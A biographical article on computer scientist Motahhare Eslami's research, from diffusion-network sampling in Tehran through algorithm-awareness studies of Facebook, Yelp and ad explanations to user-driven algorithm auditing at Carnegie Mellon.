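# Motahhare Eslami: career and research, from algorithm awareness at Illinois to Carnegie Mellon

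## Early research and the group at Illinois

Motahhare Eslami is a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University who studies what people understand about the algorithms that choose what they see online, and how people find out when those algorithms do harm. Her 2015 study of Facebook users won a best paper award at CHI, the leading conference in her field. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's profile of her lists coverage of her research in *Time*, *The Washington Post* and *Wired*.

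That field is human-computer interaction (HCI), the study of how people use computer systems and how to design those systems for them. An HCI researcher might watch people look for the privacy settings on a social network, note where they get lost, and rearrange the menus. Much of Eslami's research concerns curation algorithms, programs that select and order what a user sees. Facebook's news feed is the standard example. For someone with several hundred friends, a program picks some of the friends' posts and ranks them, rather than showing every post in the order it was written. It leaves the rest out or places them so far down that the reader never reaches them.

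An algorithm is opaque when the people it affects cannot see that it exists or how it works. If a friend's wedding photographs never appear in your feed, you can't tell whether the friend posted none or the algorithm left them out. In the abstract of *Participating and Designing around Algorithmic Sociotechnical Systems*, an Aarhus University talk, Eslami traced opacity partly to companies protecting their intellectual property and keeping malicious users from gaming the system, and partly to the design ideal of effortless use. As a result, she argued, users who get no clear feedback on the effects of their actions may act on false beliefs.

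In an algorithm audit, researchers repeatedly test an algorithm's outputs to learn about its hidden workings and its effects. To check a housing site for discrimination, for example, an auditor could set up accounts that differ only in the user's stated gender, run the same search many times from each, and compare the listings.

### Sampling networks in Tehran

Eslami's first papers are about the mathematics of how information spreads through a social network, and they include no user interviews. She published them in 2011 and 2012 as Motahareh Eslami Mehdiabadi (Illinois later catalogued her dissertation under Eslamimehdiabadi), from the computer engineering department of Sharif University of Technology in Tehran. Her main co-authors were Hamid Rabiee and Mostafa Salehi, both at Sharif. According to the university, Rabiee had worked at AT&T Bell Laboratories and Intel before joining it in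 2000.

All this work starts from the difficulty that an observer can often see when each person in a network received a piece of news but not from whom. Doctors in an epidemic similarly know when each patient fell ill but not who infected them, and the papers borrow their vocabulary by calling a person who has received the news "infected". The path that one piece of news takes is a cascade. The links that cascades travel along make up the diffusion network, which is only part of the underlying network of friendships or follows.

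The 2011 paper presented DNE, a method for working out the hidden links from the timing. *DANI* (Ramezani, Farhadi and colleagues, 2023), a later paper that Rabiee co-wrote, explains that DNE treats the spread of news as a random walk, in which each step depends only on the current position. DNE weights each possible link by the "hitting time", roughly how long such a walk takes to get from one person to another. *DANI* credits the method with speed and high accuracy on individual links, but criticizes it for treating all links alike and so missing some of those that hold communities together or join one community to the next. As a result, anyone who looks for communities in the reconstructed network will find the wrong ones.

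In 2012 the three turned from reconstructing the network to sampling it. Large networks are too big to collect whole, so researchers take a sample and hope it resembles the rest. In *Sampling from Diffusion Networks* (a 2012 conference paper, online since 2014), Eslami Mehdiabadi, Rabiee and Salehi compared two ways of sampling. Structure-based sampling explores the underlying network of friendships, then discards every link that carried no news. This is wasteful and leaves a smaller sample to measure. Diffusion-based sampling follows the paths of the news directly, which is better when possible, but the paths are often unknown.

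To put a number on the difference, they defined the accuracy of a sample as

λ = 1 − |A(true) − A(sample)| / A(true)

where A is the average of whatever one wants to measure, taken over the real diffusion network and over the sample. They measured "seeds" (the people who start a cascade), the number of cascades that pass along a link, and the length of cascades. The tests ran on four artificial networks and two real ones, a set of 1,490 political blogs and a co-authorship network of 1,589 scientists.

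As expected, diffusion-based sampling, which follows the news as it spreads, did better than structure-based sampling, but its lead depended heavily on how much of the network was sampled. The lead averaged 29% when the sample covered more than 60% of the network, 16% when it covered between 30% and 60%, and about 7% below that. Because researchers can only get a small sample of a network the size of Twitter, Eslami and her co-authors concluded that the structure-based approach, which takes fewer resources, is the better choice in practice. The method of exploring the network mattered less, with a difference of about 3% between breadth-first search, which visits all near neighbours before going further out, and a random walk, which moves from one person to a randomly chosen neighbour.

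The companion paper tried to get some of the benefit of following the news without knowing its path. Eslami Mehdiabadi, Rabiee and Salehi, in *Diffusion-Aware Sampling and Estimation in Information Diffusion Networks* (also from 2012), proposed a walk that still moves over the underlying network but leans towards links that probably carried news. The clue is the time gap. If one person got the news at time t₁ and a neighbour got it at time t₂, the method sets the probability that it passed between them at

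P = e^(−(t₂ − t₁)/α)

where α stands for how fast the cascade spreads. A short gap gives a probability near one and a long gap a probability near zero. They compared this to an interesting e-mail, which people are less and less likely to forward as time passes. The method averages these probabilities over the cascades on a link, and the walk takes the link with the resulting probability.

A walk steered like this over-represents some links, so a second step corrects for that with the Hansen-Hurwitz estimator, an old tool from survey statistics. The estimator divides each measurement by the probability of having made it, so a link that the walk is twice as likely to visit counts half as much.

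The combined method measured the traffic on links in seven networks with an average error of 9%. It beat breadth-first search by about 37% and the random walk by about 35%. Most of the gain came from the correction, and performance fell by about 30% without it. The test conditions were favourable. The cascades were simulated, even on the real networks, and the researchers used the value of α that had given the smallest error for each network. They acknowledged that an observer of most large real systems would not have this value. The corrections for seeds and for whole cascades remained theoretical because they require knowledge of the entire network.

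The list of papers in the University of Tehran's *Mostafa Salehi* includes one more from 2012, *Network Reconstruction under Compressive Sensing*, with Payam Siyari as first author. Eslami's subject then changed, although perhaps less than the titles suggest. In Tehran she had worked on a process that leaves visible traces but has a hidden mechanism, and a curation algorithm is another such process. The network papers do not address what the people at the nodes think is happening.

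### Karahalios, Hamilton and Sandvig

By 2014 Eslami was at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign. According to the record of her doctoral dissertation, *Participating and designing around algorithmic socio-technical systems* (Eslamimehdiabadi, 2019), Karrie Karahalios was her adviser, and the committee included Kevin Hamilton and Christian Sandvig. All three were also her co-authors, the only ones, on the paper that began the new line of work.

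Karahalios is a computer scientist with a doctorate in media arts and sciences from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (2004). According to a University of Illinois profile, *Karrie Karahalios*, she studies how people and communities interact online and which social signals they pick up there. In 2009 she and Eric Gilbert won a best paper award at CHI for a paper on using social media to predict how strong the tie between two people is. According to her fuller academic record at the University of Illinois, also titled *Karrie Karahalios*, she founded the university's Center for People and Infrastructures in 2011 and has co-directed it since. Eslami and Hamilton both gave the Center as their address in 2014.

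Sandvig was at the University of Michigan by then, but he and Karahalios had already written with Gilbert about social media in rural life in 2008. His part in the collaboration is clearest in *Auditing Algorithms*, a May 2014 paper on which he was first author, with Hamilton, Karahalios and Cedric Langbort. Its subtitle calls the audit "a research method for detecting discrimination on internet platforms", and the four presented it in Seattle at a meeting on data and discrimination. A year earlier they had spoken at a New York University symposium on how algorithms govern. When Eslami joined them, the group already had a method for investigating algorithms from outside. Hamilton was the first author of the paper that added users to this work, which draws on the history of design and city planning at least as much as on computer science.

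### The argument of the 2014 paper

Hamilton, Karahalios and colleagues (2014), in *A Path to Understanding the Effects of Algorithm Awareness*, asked how much users know about the algorithms behind their feeds, and how anyone could find out. Eslami was the fourth author. They presented the paper, which is mostly argument, at CHI in Toronto. It opens with an account of a party full of professors from outside computer science, almost none of whom knew that Facebook filtered their feeds. A prize-winning professor of medicine asked, "Why in the world would they do that?" Some graduate students in computer science didn't know either. The paper's only statistic comes from the group's own early survey work, which suggested that fewer than 25% of regular Facebook users were aware of the filtering, and that fewer still knew how to influence it. The group did not report the sample size or whom they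 had asked, so the number is best read as a reason to do a proper study.

Supporters of "seamless" design might see users' ignorance as a sign of success. They follow a long tradition which holds that a good interface disappears. If the designers have the right model of human behaviour, they argue, the user never needs to know what the machine is doing. Supporters of "seamful" design doubt that designers' models of people are ever good enough. They want systems to deliberately show users hints of their hidden operation, so that people can experiment and find uses nobody planned.

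The dispute is also political. Some historians and sociologists of science see a closed box as a sign that somebody has settled a question that ought to be open, such as what information a mobile app may pass on to others. Some systems also need an explanation to serve their purpose, such as electronic voting machines, because voters have to trust the count.

Hidden filtering of a feed fits neither of these positions neatly, because it makes the product easy to use but also determines what people get to read. Hamilton and colleagues borrowed a distinction from the legal scholars Ian Kerr and Jessica Earle between "preferential" predictions, which are used to offer a person what they would probably like, and "preemptive" ones, which limit what the person can get, without offering a choice and often without the person's knowledge. A feed looks preferential to its makers, but for a user who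 does not know about the filter, it seems to work much like the preemptive kind. As an example of preemptive prediction going badly wrong, the group cited the US federal housing authority, which in the 1930s rated loan applicants by a formula that included the racial composition of their neighbourhoods. Still, the group did not assume bad intent. Algorithms are kept hidden to protect trade secrets or guard authority, and they often stay opaque just because they are complicated.

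The harder half of the paper is about method. A company's feed algorithm is usually a trade secret, so one way to study it is to reverse-engineer it by working out its rules from its behaviour. An outsider may end up with a poor approximation and may break the site's terms of service. An insider has access but also a conflict of interest with an employer or partner. As the anthropologist Nick Seaver had pointed out, even a perfect reconstruction can show how a technology works but is less useful for showing how it came to work that way.

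Feeds are also hard to study because each one depends on the user's friends, settings and past behaviour, so there is no single output to examine. It is hard for users to experiment on their own feeds, because a change of settings may take a while to show and most of what appears depends on what other people post in the meantime. The company also keeps revising the algorithm, so a user who looks twice cannot be sure it is still the same.

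Researchers can survey people about what they know of an algorithm, but the resulting numbers do not show what effect that knowledge would have. They can also reveal the algorithm to people and watch what they do next, which requires a cooperative company or successful reverse engineering. Hamilton and colleagues thought that revealing the mechanism alone would not be enough, because people would also need to know what a feed's designers were trying to achieve to judge whether to trust it. A third approach is to sit down with users and try to deduce the process together.

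This last idea interested them most, and they explained it with two stories. The city planner Kevin Lynch asked residents to sketch maps of their city from memory. The sketches showed him which features people noticed and remembered. In the same way, a researcher could learn how people become aware of an algorithm, and how a wrong picture of it affects what they do, without having the "true map". In the second story, Ross Ashby, a cyberneticist at Illinois in the 1950s, built a small box with two switches and two lamps and challenged students to work out how the switches controlled the lamps. They could not do it without opening the box, but they could study their own attempts at deduction.

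This approach avoids the problem of access by studying the user's reasoning, which a researcher can observe. It also fits a change within HCI. Usability researchers once wanted users to hold an accurate mental model of a system, but many had since given that up as unattainable and asked only whether the model was useful to the user. The drawback is that such a study reveals little about the algorithm itself. The authors openly accepted this, and did not require the rough map that users and researchers drew together to be accurate. They had already begun such a study on Facebook, combining all three approaches, and it became the 2015 paper.

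In a commentary printed with the paper, Eric Baumer of Cornell University questioned both points. On access, he recalled an app store that had listed a sex-offender search as "related" to a dating app for gay men. Some of Google's own engineers said that even they found it virtually impossible to explain fully why such connections came about, so being inside the company may help less than outsiders imagine. Baumer also questioned whether awareness was the right thing to measure. The group had a prototype that sorted a user's friends into those whose posts appeared rarely, sometimes or mostly. He asked how people would interpret these categories, and whether they would read them as a measure of how close they were to their friends.

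## Doctoral research on hidden algorithms

### The Facebook study

Baumer had asked how people would interpret a list of friends whose posts "mostly" or "rarely" reached them. He got an answer within a year. In 2015, *I always assumed that I wasn’t really that close to [her]* described what happened when Eslami, Rickman and colleagues showed 40 Facebook users the posts the site had left out of their feeds.

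The researchers recruited participants in and around Champaign, Illinois, with posters, e-mails to local groups and posts on Facebook. They set quotas for gender, age, race and socioeconomic status so that the sample would roughly match the US population. The 40 participants were 18 to 64 years old, and 19 had no tie to the university. All but one used Facebook at least once a day.

The researchers first had to find out which participants knew about the filter without revealing that it existed. They asked each participant to imagine a friend, Sarah, sharing a public story with all her friends, and to say whether it would appear in their own feed. They also asked whether participants ever missed stories, and why. Twenty-five of the 40 participants (62.5%) did not know that Facebook filtered the feed. They expected to see Sarah's story, and they blamed missed stories on scrolling too fast or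 visiting too rarely.

Of the 15 who did know, 12 had noticed that some friends appeared far more often than others. Seven had reasoned that a filter must exist because nobody could read everything their friends post. Only three had heard about it from the news or from other people.

The two groups had been on Facebook for about the same length of time, had similar numbers of friends and saw similar shares of their friends' stories, but they used the site differently. Those who knew about the filter opened Facebook 27 times a day on average, against seven for the others, though a few very heavy users raised the first average. All 15 people who knew about it posted stories at least occasionally. All seven participants who managed a Facebook page or group knew about the filter, and some said the site's figures on how many people each post had reached made them suspicious. None of the six people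 who had never used the feed's settings knew about it.

Eslami and colleagues concluded that seeing an algorithm's output is not enough to reveal the algorithm, and that people who are not told about it need to use the site actively to find out. Many participants had scrolled for years without noticing anything, which supports the first claim. The second is weaker, because awareness could lead to active use instead. Someone who already knows about the filter has more reason to look for the settings that control it.

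The researchers then opened FeedVis, an application they had built to show the filter's effects. It collected up to a week of stories from a participant's friends and compared them with the participant's feed. One view put all the stories in one column and the shown ones in another, with a white background for each story that Facebook had hidden. A second view grouped friends by the share of their stories that Facebook had shown, as "rarely shown" (at most 10%), "sometimes shown" (about half) or "mostly shown" (at least 90%). In two further views, participants could rearrange the friends and the stories as they liked.

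The paper takes its title from P3, a participant who had not known about the filter. She had never seen a post from one of her friends and had assumed that the two of them weren't really that close, "so that's fine". In FeedVis she saw that the friend had been posting all along and that the filter had hidden the posts. "What the hell?!" she said. Eleven participants found that they had misjudged friends in similar ways. Seven of them had thought that the missing friends didn't post, and another participant had assumed that a friend with family troubles had closed her account.

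As for Baumer's question, many participants did treat the categories as a measure of closeness, above all for relatives. One found a brother under "sometimes shown" and insisted that he belonged under "mostly shown". On average, participants moved 43% of their friends to a different category. They were much happier with the choice of stories. Given ten shown and ten hidden stories, they switched only 17%, or three to four out of 20. The two percentages are not strictly comparable, because a friend could go into any of three categories and a story into only two. The gap still makes sense, because people want to hear from a brother but may not want to read every birthday greeting he leaves on a stranger's page, and many of the hidden stories were of that kind. More than half of the participants (21) came to appreciate the filter during the session, although nine thought that Facebook should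 not choose for them.

Two to six months later the researchers e-mailed all the participants, and 30 replied. Twenty-four were at least as satisfied with the feed as before, and six were less satisfied. The paper reports that 83% of the 30, or 25 people, changed how they used Facebook, but it also counts nine who reported no change, which would leave only 21, or 70%. Thirteen used the feed's settings for the first time, and ten changed how they dealt with friends, for instance by "liking" posts more selectively because a "like" might affect what they saw later. One participant, P3, stopped using Facebook, writing that she felt she "was being lied to."

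The sample was neither random nor national, and even a random sample of 40 people would have a margin of error of about 15 percentage points in each direction. The study had no control group and relied on participants' own reports of what they had changed. The ten who did not answer the follow-up may have felt differently from the 30 who did. The 62.5% figure is good evidence that many Facebook users around Champaign did not know about the filter in about 2014, but it is a poor guide to how many people know today.

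The number was nevertheless the part of the paper that became widely known. When the University of Illinois announced a research award for Karahalios, it called the paper a "landmark study" and listed articles about it in *Fortune* and *The Christian Science Monitor*, among others. The paper also won the best paper award at CHI.

### Folk theories and seams

While they explored FeedVis, the participants kept guessing at how the algorithm worked. Eslami, Karahalios, Sandvig and colleagues collected these guesses in a second paper, *First I “like” it, then I hide it* (2016), and identified ten “folk theories”, the informal explanations that users form of how a system works.

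A folk theory can be wrong and still be useful. Quartz's *Facebook’s news feed algorithm is so mysterious, users are developing “folk theories”* retells the paper's example, a 1986 study of home thermostats by Willett Kempton. Some people correctly think of a thermostat as a switch that turns the heating on and off. Others think it works like a tap and expect more heat the further they turn it. The second group is mistaken but in some cases uses less energy.

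The "personal engagement theory" was that the more you interact with a friend, the more of their posts you see. The paper's title comes from a user who liked posts and then hid them, to be friendly without constantly hearing about the subject. Under the "control panel theory", the user's own settings shape the feed, so someone who had once hidden a daily horoscope would see fewer horoscopes. The "eye of Providence theory" was that Facebook sees everything. One man who noticed very liberal posts from his friends took them as a sign that Facebook had worked out his politics.

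These beliefs matter because people act on them. Describing her research in 2017, Eslami gave the example of teenagers who put product names in their posts because they believed that Facebook ranked commercial words higher. When the researchers in the study set tasks such as getting a cousin's story to appear, participants used only the personal engagement and control panel theories. The theories that Facebook is all-seeing or picks posts at random suggest no obvious action. Eight of the 40 participants could think of no way to change their feeds.

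FeedVis put seamful design into practice. Its hints let people compare what went into Facebook's filter with what came out, but did not reveal the filter's rules, which the researchers did not know either. With these hints, even people who had just learned of the algorithm quickly formed theories about it. The researchers concluded that such hints may make an interface more complicated to design but could also make it easier to use. They could not tell which theories were true, so this kind of seam may leave people confident in a wrong one.

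### Ratings and advertisements

Eslami then studied people who had found a problem by themselves, whereas the Facebook participants had needed a researcher to show them the filter. *Be Careful; Things Can Be Worse than They Appear* (Eslami, Vaccaro and colleagues, 2017) compared the ratings of 803 hotels on three sites. One site's ratings were up to 37% higher than the others', particularly for hotels of low to medium quality. A later paper by Eslami identified the site as Booking.com.

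The researchers then read the reviews of 162 users who had noticed the inflated scores. These users had used their reviews to warn other travellers about the rating system. Some tried to work out how the site calculated its scores, some tried to correct for the bias, and some wrote that they no longer trusted the site. Because the researchers selected only people who had noticed the inflation, the study doesn't show how many others accepted the scores.

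That May, Eslami won a Google PhD Fellowship. According to *Eslami, Shang win Google Fellowships* (Rodarte, 2017), the award provided two to three years of support, including $34,000 a year for living expenses, tuition and fees, and a research mentor at Google. Departments nominated candidates, and Google typically chose 12 to 15 students a year. The other winner from her department was Jingbo Shang, who worked on extracting structured knowledge from text.

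Her next study was about online advertising. Many ads carry a small link such as "Why am I seeing this ad?", and in *Communicating Algorithmic Process in Online Behavioral Advertising*, Eslami, Krishna Kumaran and colleagues (2018) studied how good the explanations behind those links are. They recruited 32 people in and around San Francisco, again with quotas, and found that only five knew such explanations existed.

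Participants first looked at ads on their own devices and compared the explanations of at least five advertisers. Next they opened the page where Facebook lists the interests it has inferred about a user, which none of them had seen before. Finally they took the advertiser's role and used Facebook's ad-buying tool to target people like themselves. Twice during the study, they wrote the explanation they would have liked to get.

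Vague explanations, such as a notice that an ad was "based on your browsing" (a paraphrase of a common type), could apply to almost any ad, and 20 participants found such wording confusing. Most preferred to hear which site they had visited, or which age group and location the advertiser had chosen. Some found too much detail creepy, such as a list of the exact products they had looked at. One man targeted his imaginary ad at young music lovers who rented their homes and earned a certain income, but left out home rental and income when he wrote his explanation. He knew that an advertiser might have these facts and did not want to hear them repeated. Participants also liked explanations that mentioned something they were proud of. For example, a woman in her twenties preferred "millennial" to "between ages 20-30".

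Seeing the list of their inferred interests led 26 of the 32 participants to think less of the algorithms, a change that the paper calls "algorithm disillusionment". Twelve had begun with great faith in the algorithms ("their robots know me"), and at first many people made excuses for the mistakes they found. One man could not see why Facebook had listed Minneapolis as one of his interests until he remembered that he liked Prince, who came from there. Excuses became harder to make as people found more mistakes, such as "kayaking" on the list of a participant who had the travel app Kayak.

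Eslami and colleagues thought this was healthy, because people who see an algorithm make silly mistakes are less afraid of it. But seeing those mistakes may also reassure people too much. As the researchers note, such pages usually reveal only a small part of what a company stores about a person, and a company can hold plenty of accurate data and still draw foolish conclusions from it. They warned more directly of a related danger, that an explanation can satisfy people and be false. Interviews cannot detect this, so they called for audits as well. They also suggested that advertisers could build the explanation into the ad to make it more appealing, which would serve the advertiser at least as well as the user. Google paid for part of the research, and Eslami and Karahalios both listed Adobe Research as a second address.

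### The Yelp filter

Yelp, the site for reviews of local businesses, uses an algorithm to pick out reviews that look fake or unreliable. It moves them to a separate page and leaves them out of the business's star rating. Eslami, Vaccaro and colleagues (2019), in *User Attitudes towards Algorithmic Opacity and Transparency in Online Reviewing Platforms*, found that Yelp concealed this from the reviewers affected. While logged in, they still saw their filtered reviews on the business's main page. They had to log out or use someone else's account to discover that their reviews had been filtered.

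The researchers built a tool, ReVeal, that put a grey background behind a user's filtered reviews. They began recruiting by messaging 134 users through Yelp, but the company took the messages for advertising and told them to stop. They interviewed 15 people, nine of whom had at least one filtered review. Only three of the 15 knew that Yelp filtered reviews. One participant guessed that a review was at the top of the page because it was so good, then learned moments later that other users could not see it there. The sample is too small to estimate what the public knew, and Yelp hid its filter more thoroughly than Facebook did. But some years after the Facebook study, it was still easy to find people who did not know that an algorithm was sorting what they wrote.

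To learn what users who knew about the filter thought of it, the team read 458 posts by 242 users on Yelp's forums, written between 2010 and 2017. Across the posts and the interviews, users split almost evenly on whether Yelp should have a filter, with 33 against and 32 in favour. Four defended keeping its workings secret, arguing that people who post fake reviews would otherwise learn to beat it, and 19 objected. Another question was whether Yelp should hide the filter's existence, which 24 users opposed and none supported.

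The filter's defenders were mostly people who were doing well on Yelp. Among 150 users whose position was clear enough to classify, support for the filter rose with the number of reviews a person had written (a correlation of 0.46) and was strongest among "elite" members (0.59), who get invitations to parties with free food and whose reviews Yelp rarely filters. Business owners tended to oppose the filter (−0.23), and many believed that Yelp punished them for refusing to buy advertising. Earlier research had found no significant difference between advertisers and other businesses in the ratings of filtered reviews.

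Eslami and colleagues suggested that active users may defend the filter because they understand it better. Another possible explanation is that people whose reviews keep disappearing tend to give up, as several in the study said they would, which leaves the forums to users whose reviews are rarely filtered.

After seeing ReVeal, six of the 15 said they would write longer or more detailed reviews, or add pictures, to get past the algorithm. Seven said they would use Yelp less or leave. These were only intentions, but later research is consistent with them. In *Online Reviews* (2024), an announcement from Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, the researcher Ravichandran said that when platforms are open about how they moderate reviews, people put less effort into writing them and submit fewer. Openness also makes a platform look less biased towards advertisers, and it may discourage fake reviews.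 A company therefore has a commercial reason to hide its filter, beyond the security reason it usually gives.

The 2019 paper also described the forum threads as a kind of audit, in which users pooled their examples and argued over how the filter worked. It proposed that companies pay users for reports of bias, as many already do for reports of security flaws. Eslami's later research on everyday algorithm auditing grew from observations like this.

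### The housing audit and the dissertation

Users can only compare what they happen to see, which is rarely enough to detect housing discrimination. Researchers had rigorous methods for auditing the housing market offline, to help enforce the US Fair Housing Act, but no similar method for the web. Joshua Asplund, Eslami and colleagues set out to develop one in *Auditing Race and Gender Discrimination in Online Housing Markets* (2020). Asplund, the first author, had written his master's thesis on the same subject under Karahalios.

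The team used "sock puppets", artificial users with profiles built to resemble those of a particular demographic group. In one audit they counted and classified the housing advertisements each profile received. In another they compared the order in which major property sites listed homes for different profiles. They were looking for indirect discrimination, in which results vary with race or gender even if the system never uses these traits explicitly. The dataset released with the paper covers 7 December 2018 to 19 March 2019.

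The researchers found that the number and type of housing ads varied with the user's apparent race, and that the property recommendations showed gender bias. An outside audit can establish that such a difference exists, but is much less able to show whether the advertiser, the ad network or the property site caused it. A regulator would need to know the cause before telling anyone to fix it.

Eslami had her doctorate by the time the paper came out. The record of her dissertation is dated 5 December 2019 and lists Brian Bailey and Hari Sundaram on the committee with Karahalios, Hamilton and Sandvig. She claimed three contributions. She had studied how people deal with opaque algorithms and found that they try to add the missing seams themselves, much as the Booking.com reviewers did when they warned other travellers. She had also built two seamful designs, FeedVis and ReVeal, to show people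 that an algorithm exists, and had tested what happens when people learn something about how an algorithm decides.

The advertising study had suggested that people can be satisfied with much less than full disclosure. In the dissertation's work on review filtering, Eslami found that giving people more information about how the algorithm had reached a decision helped them understand the decision but made them no more likely to agree with it. This casts doubt on the hope that companies can resolve disputes by explaining their algorithms. It also fits her finding on Yelp that people's opinions of the filter were related to what they stood to gain or lose, which an explanation doesn't change.

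## The move to Carnegie Mellon and the study of audits by users

Eslami next studied audits that people start by themselves while using a system, like the one on Yelp's forums. By October 2021 she was at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh. According to the Knight-Georgetown Institute (KGI), she is an assistant professor in two units of the university's School of Computer Science. The Human-Computer Interaction Institute combines computer science with design and the behavioural sciences. The Software and Societal Systems Department, formerly the Institute for Software Research, covers software engineering and the effects of software on society. The Carnegie Bosch Institute's *cbi 2025 faculty host directory* lists her research areas as AI accountability and the social implications of AI, which fit both units about equally.

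Eslami shared the senior role on three of the papers below with Kenneth Holstein, who works on involving ordinary people and experts in the design of AI. In 2019, Holstein and others reported that product teams were often surprised by users' complaints after checking their systems thoroughly for bias. Hong Shen and Alicia DeVos, a student who later published as Alicia DeVrio, were joint first authors of the 2021 paper that began the work. Another student, Wesley Hanwen Deng, led a study of technology companies. Jason Hong commented on the first two papers and co-wrote a later one about Twitter.

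The US National Science Foundation supported the 2021 and 2022 papers under award IIS-2040942, from a programme on fairness in AI that it ran with Amazon. Amazon and Cisco also gave the group separate research awards.

### Everyday algorithm auditing

*Everyday Algorithm Auditing* (Shen, DeVos and colleagues, 2021) named the behaviour and defined it as the ways in which everyday users "detect, understand, and/or interrogate problematic machine behaviors" through their day-to-day use of a system. Such auditing is much looser than the audit of housing sites that Eslami had helped to run, since a person who notices a bad result and complains about it online has already begun an audit.

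The group collected 15 cases, starting from well-known ones and searching news and social media for more. In one, a programmer found that Google Photos had labelled his Black friends as "gorillas". In another, an entrepreneur's Apple Card credit limit was 20 times his wife's, although she had the better credit score. TikTok users found that the app suppressed videos by LGBTQ people and people of colour, and worked together to watch and comment on those videos so that more people would see them.

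Nine of the 15 cases began with a researcher, programmer, engineer or technology entrepreneur. One was the Harvard professor Latanya Sweeney, who formally audited Google's advertising after an ordinary search for her own name brought up an ad suggesting an arrest record. Shen and colleagues counted such cases because the discovery came from everyday use, whatever the person's skills. This definition is reasonable, but it makes the collection weaker evidence about people with no technical background.

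Users notice harms that experts miss, partly because some harms appear only in situations nobody thought to test. One product team spent many months removing gender and racial bias from a system that writes captions for images, then learned after the release that the system was labelling mosques and synagogues as "churches". Other harms are obvious only to people with a particular background. An engineer noticed that Google Translate turned Persian condolences into English "congratulations" when the sentence addressed people from certain countries, such as Lebanon. An auditor who knew no Persian would have had no reason to try that sentence.

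In a crowdsourced audit, researchers hire people to do small, separate tasks, and the workers may not know what the audit is for. In an everyday audit, users can talk to each other and decide together what to try next. In 2019, for example, YouTubers who suspected that the site was cutting off advertising revenue from LGBTQ videos collected keywords and checked each other's examples. Shen and colleagues compared such groups to what the philosopher Nancy Fraser called "counterpublics", in which members of disadvantaged groups work out their own view of an issue, apart from the main public debate.

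This evidence shows that users sometimes catch what experts miss, but not how often, because a search of news and social media mostly finds audits that somebody noticed. Suspicions that came to nothing and harms that no user spotted are missing from the 15 cases. The group acknowledged this and described its account of how audits unfold as "a set of untested assumptions".

### The cropped photographs

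The researchers examined four of the cases closely: the Yelp and Booking.com disputes from Eslami's doctoral years, and two about how Twitter cropped photographs. Twitter used to trim large images to fit the feed. A program predicted which part of a picture people were most likely to look at, a property called saliency, and kept that part in the preview.

In September 2020 Colin Madland, a doctoral student, was trying to work out why Zoom kept erasing a Black colleague's head when the colleague used a virtual background. He posted a screenshot of the two of them side by side on Twitter. Twitter's preview showed only Madland, who is white. He swapped the two halves and posted the picture again, but the preview still showed only him.

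Other users tested their own pictures. One put the politicians Mitch McConnell and Barack Obama at opposite ends of a long image, and the preview showed McConnell whichever end he was on. Somebody suggested that the reason might be McConnell's red tie, since Obama's was blue. The user swapped the ties, and the preview still showed McConnell. People then varied the background, the contrast and the number of faces, and tried cartoon characters and dogs. The head of an engineering team at Twitter explained that the program did not use facial recognition. This helped narrow down the possible causes, but a program without facial recognition can still select some faces more often than others.

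Twitter replied that it had tested the program for bias before using it. Li, Kingsley and colleagues (2023) describe what followed in *Participation and Division of Labor in User-Driven Algorithm Audits*. On 1 October 2020 the company explained in a blog post how the program worked, acknowledged that it could do harm, and apologised. In May 2021 it removed the program, and that summer it published the code and held a contest to find further biases in it. The users' tests also led experts to measure statistically how unequally the program had treated racial and gender groups.

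The other Twitter case began earlier and drew little discussion. In January 2019 the news site VentureBeat posted a picture of two women and two men, and Twitter's preview cut off both women's heads but kept the men's. A user pointed this out, but few people replied and hardly anyone ran tests. When the complaint resurfaced in September 2020, more than a thousand people "liked" it but very few discussed it. Shen and colleagues checked whether the race case had spread because the people behind it were better known, but found that people in both cases had large followings. They suggested that the Black Lives Matter movement had made people more alert to racial bias in 2020, and that the race tests spread because they were easy to copy and vary, like a meme, but they left the question open. Both complaints were about the same program, and nobody had compared how much harm each problem did.

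### How people look for bias

The 2021 paper relied on public traces that users had left. For *Toward User-Driven Algorithm Auditing*, DeVos, Dhabalia and colleagues (2022) watched how 23 people search. The participants were 20 to 64 years old, and the researchers gave priority to people from marginalised groups. Nobody who described themselves as very conservative volunteered.

Each participant first spent about an hour searching Google Images while thinking aloud. The researchers asked them to search for pictures of a librarian, a thug, a wedding, a beautiful woman and one person nagging another, all of which they expected to give skewed results. Participants then tried their own ideas. Over the next 14 days, 22 of them sent in 160 reports of possible harm on the sites they used. They came across 74 of these during ordinary use and found the other 86 by looking for them. Finally, groups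 of three to five discussed some of the reports in four workshops.

Participants' own lives heavily influenced what they looked for. A plus-size participant searched for "group of people" and noticed that the results lacked larger bodies. Another searched for a maid because she remembered the film *The Help*, in which the maids are Black women. Participants also found problems the researchers had not planned for. The team had chosen the wedding search because it expected the results to show Western, Christian ceremonies, but several participants also pointed out that no disabled people were getting married. Participants often ran a second search for comparison, such as "bad neighborhood" after "good neighborhood".

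The participants were less good at working out what they had found. They described the problem as both harmful and caused by an algorithm in only 77 of the 160 reports, partly because the researchers encouraged people to send in doubtful cases and paid $5 for each of the first six reports. But the interviews had similar problems. Looking at results for "beautiful woman", one participant thought every race was represented, while another saw nobody with a different skin tone. Some people searched for a term because they expected bias and then decided, on little or no evidence, that they had found it. Others made the opposite mistake and treated the results as facts about the world. One saw mostly women in a set of pictures and concluded that it must be "a predominantly women's field".

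Determining causes was even harder. In one workshop, the group discussed a participant who had searched YouTube for "game design for beginners" and kept getting videos by or for men. The group could not tell whether YouTube favoured men or was responding to the participant's history, and wanted to know the participant's age, gender, past searches and ad settings. DeVos and colleagues proposed that reports should include such details and that other users should be able to ask the reporter questions. The researchers later built WeAudit, a platform on which users compare and discuss the outputs of generative AI.

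The 2021 paper makes this problem smaller by distinguishing harms that a single example can establish from harms that only show up in a pattern. Google Photos should never label a Black person as a gorilla, so nobody needs to show how often it happens or why. But one arrest ad next to Sweeney's name proved little, so she had to search for many names and compare the results statistically. Shen and colleagues suggested that in such cases users could raise the suspicion and experts could test it, much as happened at Twitter.

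Such an arrangement is worthwhile only if users find things that experts would miss. The 2022 study could not show whether they do, because no team of experts searched the same sites for comparison. The study is good evidence that a varied group of people will think of a range of places to look, but much weaker evidence that they can judge what they find.

### What companies do with users' reports

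Some companies had already begun to recruit users for audits. For *Understanding Practices, Challenges, and Opportunities for User-Engaged Algorithm Auditing in Industry Practice*, Deng, Shen and colleagues (2023; preprint 2022) interviewed 12 practitioners at nine technology companies, all of whom had tried involving users. Eleven of them also helped to design a model audit report and two ways of organising an audit, one run by developers and the other by users. The researchers used these designs mainly to get participants to talk about what could go wrong.

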